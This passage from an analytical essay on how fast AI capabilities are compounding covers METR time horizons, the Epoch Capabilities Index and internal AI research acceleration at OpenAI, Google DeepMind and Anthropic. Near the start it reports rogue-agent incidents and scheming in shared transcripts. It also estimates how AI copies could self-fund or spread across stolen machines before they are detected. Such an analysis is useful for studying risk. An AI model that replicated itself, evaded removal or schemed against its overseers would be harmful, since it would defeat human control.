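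These cases show that such behaviour happens, but not how often. Outside researchers found the wiki posts, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode. It has since begun publishing cases, starting with six in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It published four more in October, including two that it rated "critical" and discovered or disclosed only months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover such events.

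Calculating a rate also requires counting the comparable runs in which an agent could have done the same thing and didn't. Even the number of events is unclear, because the Hugging Face incident could count as one or as 1,200. Counting it as 1,200 would greatly overstate the evidence, since the agents influenced one another.

Counts of public reports have the same problem. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study that found 698 incidents of scheming in more than 180,000 transcripts shared on the social network X. The study found that reports rose 4.9-fold in six months, which would be a doubling time of about 2.6 months. But people tend to share the strangest conversations, and more users or more interest in the subject would also increase the count.

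### What a growth rate would need

Self-funded copies of an AI agent can multiply only if their income covers running costs, set-up costs and losses. Tests have measured some of these quantities, but never all of them for the same agent.

| Quantity | Nearest measurement | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Income per copy | At most $11,182 in a simulated year | Real profit, and income when many copies compete |
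| Running cost | $1 to $2 an hour for Qwen3.6-27B | Cost for more capable models |
| Set-up cost | 30 to 60 minutes per copy | Time to find a target and overcome real defences |
| Rate of loss | None | How long copies last when people try to remove them |

At $1 to $2 an hour, a copy of Qwen3.6-27B costs roughly $730 to $1,460 a month to run. Claude Opus 5's vending balance works out to no more than about $930 a month. It would be a mistake to combine these figures in one formula, because Claude Opus 5 is a much stronger model than Qwen3.6-27B and earned the money in a simulation.

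Copies on stolen machines don't need an income, so their growth depends on whether the average copy makes more than one lasting copy before someone shuts it down. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If copies were lost at a steady rate and half lasted more than ten days, the average copy would last about two weeks. On Palisade's easy targets, Qwen3.6-27B would make a copy about every two hours, allowing for failed attempts. Even if it were a hundred times slower against real targets, the population would still grow until suitable machines ran out.

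The ten-day figure comes from ordinary intrusions and may be far too long for an AI model, which may be easier to notice because it transfers huge files and keeps expensive chips busy. If the average copy lasted a day and needed two days to make another, the population would shrink, even if the model did very well in Palisade's test.

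## The record across model releases: the length of task AI can complete

There is little data on growth within a single run of an AI system, but data on growth from one model release to the next goes back to 2019. The best-known measure of this growth is METR's time horizon, which rates models by the length of task they can complete. Task length has no upper limit, so it can show geometric growth for longer than most benchmark scores, which are percentages and stop at 100.

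### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They combined 66 short software tasks with two sets of longer ones, HCAST and RE-Bench. HCAST covers software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours each.

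METR first times people on the tasks. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to work as fast as they can from much the same instructions as the agents get. People typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Fithian notes that METR had no usable times for 29 percent of the tasks in the suite it used in early 2026, and relied on an expert's estimate for those.

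Agents then attempt the same tasks, with about six separate runs at each one. A program marks every run as a success or a failure, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here t is the length of the task, p is the agent's chance of completing it, and p/(1 − p) is the odds of success. More capable agents have a higher α, and β is how much the logarithm of the odds falls each time the task doubles in length. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent has a 50 percent chance of success. The odds there are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so h = 2^(α/β).

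Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon was about a quarter of its 50 percent horizon, which makes the slope, β, about 0.7. With that slope, the odds of success are h/t, where h is the 50 percent horizon and t is the length of the task. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours would complete 92 percent of one-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 20 percent of 48-hour tasks. Doubling its horizon would double its odds on a task of any length.

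The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR's first line had an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. Release dates are not used to estimate the horizons, so the method does not force the points onto a line.

A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds in about half of its attempts at tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The success rate is an average, and an agent's chance of success varies between tasks of the same length. According to METR, GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always failed on another third, and its results on the rest varied from run to run. The human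 times come from people who were new to the task, like a freelancer or a new hire. Someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

### The doubling time

METR first estimated in March 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated new horizons for 14 models. The table gives the doubling time for three starting dates.

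| Models released since | Doubling time, first version | Doubling time, January 2026 | Growth per year, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Most of the drop in doubling time from seven months to about four, which people often attribute to this revision, comes from the choice of starting date. Over the whole period, the doubling time didn't change, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. From 2023 onward, where METR re-estimated the models, the new tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth.

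They did so by lowering the estimates for older models and raising those for newer ones, which tilted the line.

| Model | Released | Horizon, first version | Horizon, January 2026 | 95 percent interval, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
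| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

METR says it had no strict rule for choosing tasks and that the new suite probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time therefore depends on the tasks as well as the models. As Zhao points out, the two versions also share 155 tasks, so they aren't independent checks on each other.

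By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When an agent succeeds on nearly every task, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50 percent lies beyond most of the data, so a few extra successes or failures can change the estimate a lot. In May, METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

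### The November 2026 update

METR responded by adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. It published the results in November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

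A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year, and it agrees reasonably well with the earlier data. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours. If horizons kept doubling at that rate, they would pass 40 hours in a little over six months.

METR also tested models on tasks that require judgment and matter for automating AI research. According to Newsroom America, models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The news report suggests that the way companies train models explains these results. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction.

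We can't get a growth rate from the evaluation-design result. If none of the designs were useful, the models might be improving quickly but still be below the standard, or not improving at all. The exponential trend therefore covers the part of research that is easiest to score. A loop in which AI improves AI also needs good choices about what to work on, and we don't yet have a comparable curve for those choices.

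### The case for a plateau

Ge and colleagues published their S-curve in February 2026, so we can now compare it with later models. They fitted

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where d is the release date, σ is the standard S-curve that rises from 0 to 1, and γ is the ceiling. They chose the three parameters, γ, δ₁ and δ₂, to make the squared errors in minutes as small as possible.

Because errors are measured in minutes, the models released before 2024 have almost no effect on the fit, even though they supply much of the evidence for an exponential. If the curve misses GPT-4's 5.4 minutes by half, that adds about 7 to the total squared error, while missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by only a tenth adds about 300.

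Ge and colleagues put the turning point of the S-curve at June 6, 2025. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at that point. Leading models from around that date had horizons of 94 minutes (o3, in April) and 109 minutes (Grok 4, in July), so the curve should level off at roughly three to four hours.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in the paper's data, already had an estimated 4.8-hour horizon on the same tasks. But the interval around that estimate extended below two hours, so a plateau was still possible. For Opus 4.6, even the low end of the interval was above four hours. The newer task suite lengthens some recent models' horizons, GPT-5's by 55 percent, but that can't explain a horizon of a full working week, which is at least ten times the ceiling.

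Their second model, in which separate technologies multiply together, has held up better. With two technologies, it is

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning),

where "base" and "reasoning" each follow an S-curve. The fitted turning points were November 2024 for the base and June 2026 for reasoning, so on this account growth would only recently have begun to slow. The November update shows no slowdown, but it covers only a few months after June. The model is also hard to refute, because anyone can add another S-curve when a new training method appears.

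Ge and colleagues found the data inconclusive, and in the same month Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, concluded that the data couldn't distinguish between the candidate curves.

### The case for super-exponential growth

Some people think the same chart shows faster-than-exponential growth. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) estimated that horizons had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. METR's January doubling times are also shorter for later starting dates.

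A single change of pace could produce the same pattern. Suppose horizons doubled every eight months until the end of 2023 and every four months afterwards. A line fitted to all the data would give a doubling time between four and eight months, and the estimate would fall as the starting date of the fit moved towards 2024.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January revision, reports that the length of task AI can complete grew roughly threefold a year before 2024 and has grown roughly tenfold a year since. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of computing budgets. Companies could multiply spending on this training very quickly while it was small, but once it is a large part of the budget, it can't grow much faster than the budget does.

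The slowdown hadn't begun by November 2026, when horizons were still growing tenfold a year. That is a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, slightly longer than the 89 days METR found in January for models since 2024. The two estimates use different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it fits a one-time increase in the growth rate better than steady acceleration.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which the model is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the usual 50 percent horizon over the same period.

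Most of the difference can come from geometry, because success falls more slowly with task length for people than for agents. If we plot the log-odds of success against the logarithm of task length, people and agents each give a downward-sloping line, and the new horizon is where the two lines cross. When an agent improves, its line moves up. Its 50 percent horizon moves by that rise divided by the steepness of its line, while the crossing point moves by the same rise divided by the difference in steepness between the two lines. That difference is smaller, so the crossing point moves further. If the human line is 72 percent as steep as the agent's, the crossing point moves about 3.6 times as fast, which is enough to shorten 6.8 months to 1.9.

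If the agent's line were as shallow as the human line and above it, the two would never cross, and the horizon would be infinite. An agent could reach that point without being dramatically better than people at anything. The measure also depends on how reliable the human testers were, which METR has generally not emphasised.

The 50 percent horizon could also become infinite. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance per hour of making a mistake it can't repair, and this rate falls by one percentage point every month. In the half-life model, the horizon is ln(2) divided by the rate, so it starts at about 7 hours. It reaches 14 hours after five months and 28 hours after seven and a half, and becomes infinite after ten, when the rate reaches zero, even though the agent's underlying skill improves by the same amount every month.

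This gives a real reason to expect horizons to grow super-exponentially at some point, since agents could learn to catch their mistakes. It is a much weaker reason to expect an explosion in capability because, as Ord points out, an agent's horizon could go to infinity while its other abilities lag behind. For example, an agent that always stays on track in a long software project might still be poor at deciding which projects are worth doing.

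### Errors in the human times

Every horizon depends on METR's figures for how long its tasks take people, and the data are weakest for long tasks. In the January 2026 suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* doubts the estimates for a task its author wrote, because METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard one.

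The measured times have problems too, because METR averages only successful attempts, which can make the times too short. The same contributor argues that a task that takes people 1 to 10 hours and one that takes 1 to 100 would have about the same measured time, presumably because only the quicker attempts at the second task succeed. METR instead suspects that its times are too long, since its testers had less context than people who do similar work every day.

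*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates how much errors like these matter. If every human time were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Uncertainty about the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14 percent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

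The doubling time is so stable because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length affects the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have caused such an error by using stronger testers on harder tasks, though we can't test this with the public data. In that case, the long tasks would take a tester of constant skill longer than the measured times indicate. If each doubling in measured length is 1.25 doublings for that tester, a measured doubling time of four months is really 3.2 months.

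The recent results also depend on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* observes that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's data had only 14 tasks of that length. The topics were public, so a company could have trained its models on similar work, perhaps without intending to affect the chart. One reader replied that the trend also rests on the previous six years and on similar trends in other datasets. This is a good defence of the long-run doubling time, but it doesn't help much in judging whether growth sped up in 2025.

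Horizon estimates at higher reliability are less certain. Moss argues that METR's 80 percent horizons are about ten times too long, because METR's calculation treats each task as having the typical difficulty for its length. Real tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, so it would delay forecasts by only about a year. METR (2026) acknowledges a related weakness in its curve, which has only two parameters. If an agent gets better at the hardest tasks, the fitted curve flattens, which can lower the agent's 80 percent horizon even though it hasn't become worse at any task.

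### Whether equal steps in time are equal steps in difficulty

A chart with a logarithmic scale gives the step from 3 minutes to 30 the same height as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although Fithian found the first step much easier for AI. The study, of 228 tasks and 26 AI models, used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. Each AI has an ability α, each task has a difficulty θ, and the odds of success follow

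ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − βθ.

METR's method in effect assumes that θ rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian estimated the shape of that relationship from the data and found it close to linear, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. So a model with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have quite similar chances of success on tasks of every length.

The new curves also predicted results on unseen tasks better than the comparison curve did on all 12 measures Fithian used, although many margins were small. The new curves substantially changed the estimated horizons of several models from around the time of GPT-4, in some cases moving them outside METR's 95 percent intervals. METR (2026) had thought this kind of change to the method was relatively unlikely to do that.

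The overall trend held, apparently because METR's chart measures general ability on these tasks, expressed in minutes, more accurately than it measures the length of task a model can do. When Fithian rescaled the models' abilities to fit the chart, they matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, and more closely than Fithian's own horizons did.

Fithian also warns that the relationship between human time and difficulty may change for tasks longer than those in the data, which went up to about 30 hours. Horizons could rise sharply with only a small gain in ability if difficulty again levels off as tasks get longer, or stall while ability keeps improving if difficulty climbs steeply. The week-long tasks in the November update are in this range, so a bend in the curve there, in either direction, may come from the tasks and not the models.

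### The problem of scale

All of these disputes assume that the quantity on the vertical axis has a meaningful growth rate. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI capability does. To say that capability is growing exponentially, or that one model was a bigger leap than another, we need an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere. Celsius is an interval scale because a one-degree rise is the same at any temperature.

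Benchmark scores don't work this way. A rise from 98 to 99 percent halves the number of errors, while a rise from 50 to 51 percent cuts it by only 2 percent. Lewis thinks every measure has this problem, because nobody knows exactly how it relates to capability. The measure may stretch some parts of the range and squeeze others, so a straight line in it could correspond to almost any rising curve in capability.

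On METR's chart, the horizon grows exponentially, but the ability α that Fithian estimates from the same runs grows linearly. A fixed gain in α multiplies the odds of success on every task by the same factor, so the odds also grow exponentially, as in Ord's chess example. These three descriptions imply the same result on every test, so no further testing could show which of them is the growth of capability.

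The best reply is that an hour of skilled work has a meaning outside the test. Doubling the hours a person needs for a task doubles both the wages and the working days. At $120 an hour, a 40-hour task costs $4,800 and an 80-hour task costs $9,600. Hours of work may also be a better scale than ability for measuring compounding, because an agent that reinvests its earnings is paid for finished work. The cost of running the agent matters too, but the earlier reanalysis of METR's runs found no rise in that cost relative to human pay as horizons grew.

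I find this reply convincing for the length of tasks but less so for their value.

An AI that can do 80-hour tasks isn't necessarily twice as useful as one that can do 40-hour tasks, particularly if someone can split the work into shorter parts and check each one.

The reply also works only where the time a task takes humans predicts how hard it is for AI. Fithian notes that METR found a low correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same in 2026 across a broad range of economically relevant work. METR has seen similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of valuable work.

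A model's time horizon also does not directly show which jobs it could replace. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that many posts sharing METR's chart imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading of an eight-hour horizon. METR's tasks are mostly technical, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times come from people new to the work. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it scored the work automatically.

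### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. It also relies on item-response theory, but it doesn't convert the result into human time or any other outside unit. The index can therefore cover many more kinds of test than METR's chart, but its scores are harder to interpret. It makes no sense to say that a model's ECI has doubled, just as 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10.

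We can still ask whether the score is rising faster than before. METR estimates, based on the ECI, that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range around that estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. The true change in pace could be different if one ECI point represents more or less progress at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

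The ECI and the time horizon don't fully agree on when progress sped up. If a fixed gain in ECI multiplied the horizon by a fixed factor, doubling the pace on the ECI would have halved the horizon's doubling time, from three to four months before October 2025 to about two. The estimates for Anthropic's models are compatible with this, since they rose from 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in two and a half months. But they are also compatible with no growth, because the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is no higher than the estimate for Opus 4.5. The November figure of 3.6 months, which covers leading models from more than one company, shows no such drop in doubling time.

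Epoch AI also tested for an earlier acceleration, around the arrival of models trained to reason, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated*. It found one on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a machine learning benchmark, but that benchmark had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. Epoch AI cautions that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

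A high score on the index doesn't guarantee good results at work. Epoch AI gave some of its own tasks to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest ECI scores. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. Converting the index into task length adds another source of error. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that 80 percent horizons inferred from ECI scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI has measured on its own research work.

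## Evidence from inside AI companies

Benchmark trends can show that models are improving faster, but not why. AI companies' internal data might show the cause, because these companies know how much of their research AI does, how often the AI succeeds and how quickly their unreleased models improve. If AI progress has started to compound because AI is helping to build better AI, the signs should appear in these companies' records first. The quantity to look for is AI research acceleration, the factor by which using AI speeds up AI progress.

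Companies mostly count things that are easier to measure, such as tokens, lines of code or experiments. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as before, with Claude writing more than 80 percent of it by May 2026. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity, and a team can write far more code without finishing its next model any sooner.

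### Trials with software developers

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

That result is now out of date. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded from a follow-up study that newer models do speed developers up, probably by more than the raw data suggest. Some developers had refused to take part, or had withheld certain tasks, because they didn't want to do that work without AI, so the tasks that remained were the ones where AI helped least. Many developers had also begun running several agents at once, which makes time per task a poor measure, because someone with four agents on four tasks may take longer over each one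 and still finish more in a day.

The gap between what the developers felt and what METR measured is still a reason to distrust surveys. METR (2026) raised this gap in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which cited a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has published internal figures in two reports with the main title *Research acceleration*, one in September 2026 and one in November 2026. The November report has the most informative figure. Of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents completed 23 percent without help in March and 46 percent in October.

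In METR's time-horizon method, the odds of success on a task rise in proportion to the horizon. The odds here rose from 0.30 to 0.85, so if the same relationship holds for OpenAI's work, the horizon grew about 2.9-fold in seven months, doubling every 4.6 months. That is a little slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months for benchmark tasks, but it is still fast growth on work that people wanted done.

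However, the tasks changed over time. Researchers choose what to give an agent, and OpenAI found that they were delegating harder and longer work. If the October tasks were harder than the March ones, the agents improved by more than the two percentages suggest. But for the September report, OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded, and it left out tasks with unclear outcomes, on which agents may do worse.

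Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. In the six months before the September report, researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful longer tasks, those of four to eight hours.

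Spending on agents has grown much faster than their success rate. In mid-August, the median researcher was using just over $600 of AI a day at list prices. In the November report, the median is $2,400 and the heaviest users reach $23,000. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports the same pace, based on Epoch AI's analysis of the data. If use doubled every month for five more months, the median researcher would be using about $77,000 a day, so growth has to slow soon unless prices collapse. Willison (2026) guesses that a new internal model caused a jump in usage in late July. If so, part of the growth was a one-time response to a better tool.

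OpenAI also compared the hours its research agents ran with the hours its researchers worked. Until June 2026, the agents' combined total was lower. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. An agent's hour may be worth much more or much less than a person's, and the agents did very little of some jobs, so we can't treat this as a quadrupling of the research staff. OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's categories of AI research (deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating). Output in every category had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the total.

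There are signs that agents have removed some obstacles for researchers. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of OpenAI's main support channels. Attendance has fallen at several teams' help sessions, and one team has stopped holding them to work on other improvements. Among researchers who run experiments, the number per person reached a record in August. But OpenAI's computing power also grew a great deal over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, because the hardest tasks to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

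In August, new security rules restricted work on the company's Astra models, and in the following week the computing assigned to Astra in one group of training workloads fell by 59 percent. Other models took up about 85 percent of the computing Astra lost. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, as we would expect if the computing-bottleneck argument is right.

### Google DeepMind

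In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026). Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and more investment by the organisation.

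This steadiness is striking because AI's share of coding rose so much. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI generated 25 percent of new code at Google in October 2024, 50 percent by autumn 2025 and 75 percent in 2026. Google's data are therefore good evidence that AI can write most of a company's code without visibly changing the pace of its research.

The lab also found that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If every change used to take the same amount of human time, and AI removed all of it from the other 12 percent, the same staff could make only about 14 percent more changes. AI presumably saves time on the 88 percent as well, but the figure doesn't show how much.

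Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true. AI may have become much more helpful between the two dates, or it may be contributing a great deal while new ideas get harder to find, which would keep progress steady. The interview doesn't show which explanation is right, so the October measurement deserves more weight.

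### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic is the only one of the three companies whose acceleration an outside group has measured in depth. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR accepted free tokens but no payment.

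METR estimates that the pace of progress has roughly doubled since October 2025, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). METR plotted each model's score against a date and fitted one straight line to the earlier models and a steeper one to the later models. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the day when most employees got access. The later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one, so the last year brought roughly as much progress as two years at the old pace.

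The 95 percent interval around that figure, from 1.5 to 2.8, omits much of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only errors in the models' scores. The slope also depends on how widely METR assumes the benchmark tasks vary in difficulty, because that determines how far apart two scores are on the index. Other reasonable assumptions give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

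Adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later years look unusually fast. All of these figures concern clearly specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely they track more open-ended abilities.

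METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 percent of the rise, the other factors alone would have raised it to 1.2. AI research acceleration would then be about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2).

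Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) points out that two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic removed that explanation from the published text.

Redactions affect the whole assessment. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions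 made them harder to check.

Outsiders therefore have a benchmark trend they can debate and METR's judgment that evidence they cannot see supports it. That judgment is more credible because METR kept control of its conclusions and disclosed some awkward facts. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities.

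Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August it told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2x and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

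### One jump or a steeper line

The scores on the AECI chart could also reflect a single jump rather than a faster pace of progress. Anthropic's Mythos models, a new family above its Opus family, scored much higher than their predecessors. If this was a one-time jump, a line fitted through the scores before and after it would look steeper even if the pace was otherwise unchanged.

Mowshowitz thinks someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have believed this. The unreleased models are evidence against it because they kept improving after Mythos. Including them raised the estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

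A combination of a jump and faster growth is harder to rule out. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a new slope after it, and found that a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted the points quite well. In this version, the pace still increases, but by less than METR estimated, and some of last year's progress came from a jump that may not happen again.

The timing is also a problem, because a better model can't speed up research on the day it arrives. People need time to learn to use it, and the improved methods then have to go through a training run. If Mythos caused the acceleration, the line should steepen some time after the jump. When dprkay delayed the change by ten weeks, the new slope was 1.69 times the old one. If the line steepened immediately, that would instead suggest that an earlier model, such as Opus 4.5, had started the acceleration.

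| Analysis of the AECI | New slope divided by old slope |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| METR, with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with a jump and a ten-week delay | 1.69 |

Every version has a slope ratio above 1, so the evidence for some acceleration is stronger than the evidence for any particular amount. The result also depends on which models are included. According to dprkay, scores for Anthropic's models other than Mythos have lately risen by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. This difference can't last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. The smaller models may be catching up by learning from Mythos's output, a technique called distillation, in which case the 35-point slope partly reflects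 progress that Mythos had already made.

dprkay's own guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. This would matter a great deal for compounding, since a series of straight lines on the index, each steeper than the last, would amount to super-exponential growth in task length. The scores are too noisy to confirm it.

### Company work and benchmark trends

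Sceptics have also used the figures from OpenAI and Google. Naam used them to estimate the length of task that agents complete with 80 percent reliability in the companies' own research. He then converted the same models' ECI scores into METR time horizons to find the task length that benchmark trends imply. It was 33 times his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times his estimate for Google.

The ratios are even larger if the comparison uses the best models available from any company on September 1. The conversion then gives an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his central estimate for Google (about 9 minutes). He adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict.

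If Naam is right, AI can do much less in a research lab than we would expect from its benchmark scores, and a loop in which AI improves AI is also much further off. Three replies to this argument are partly convincing.

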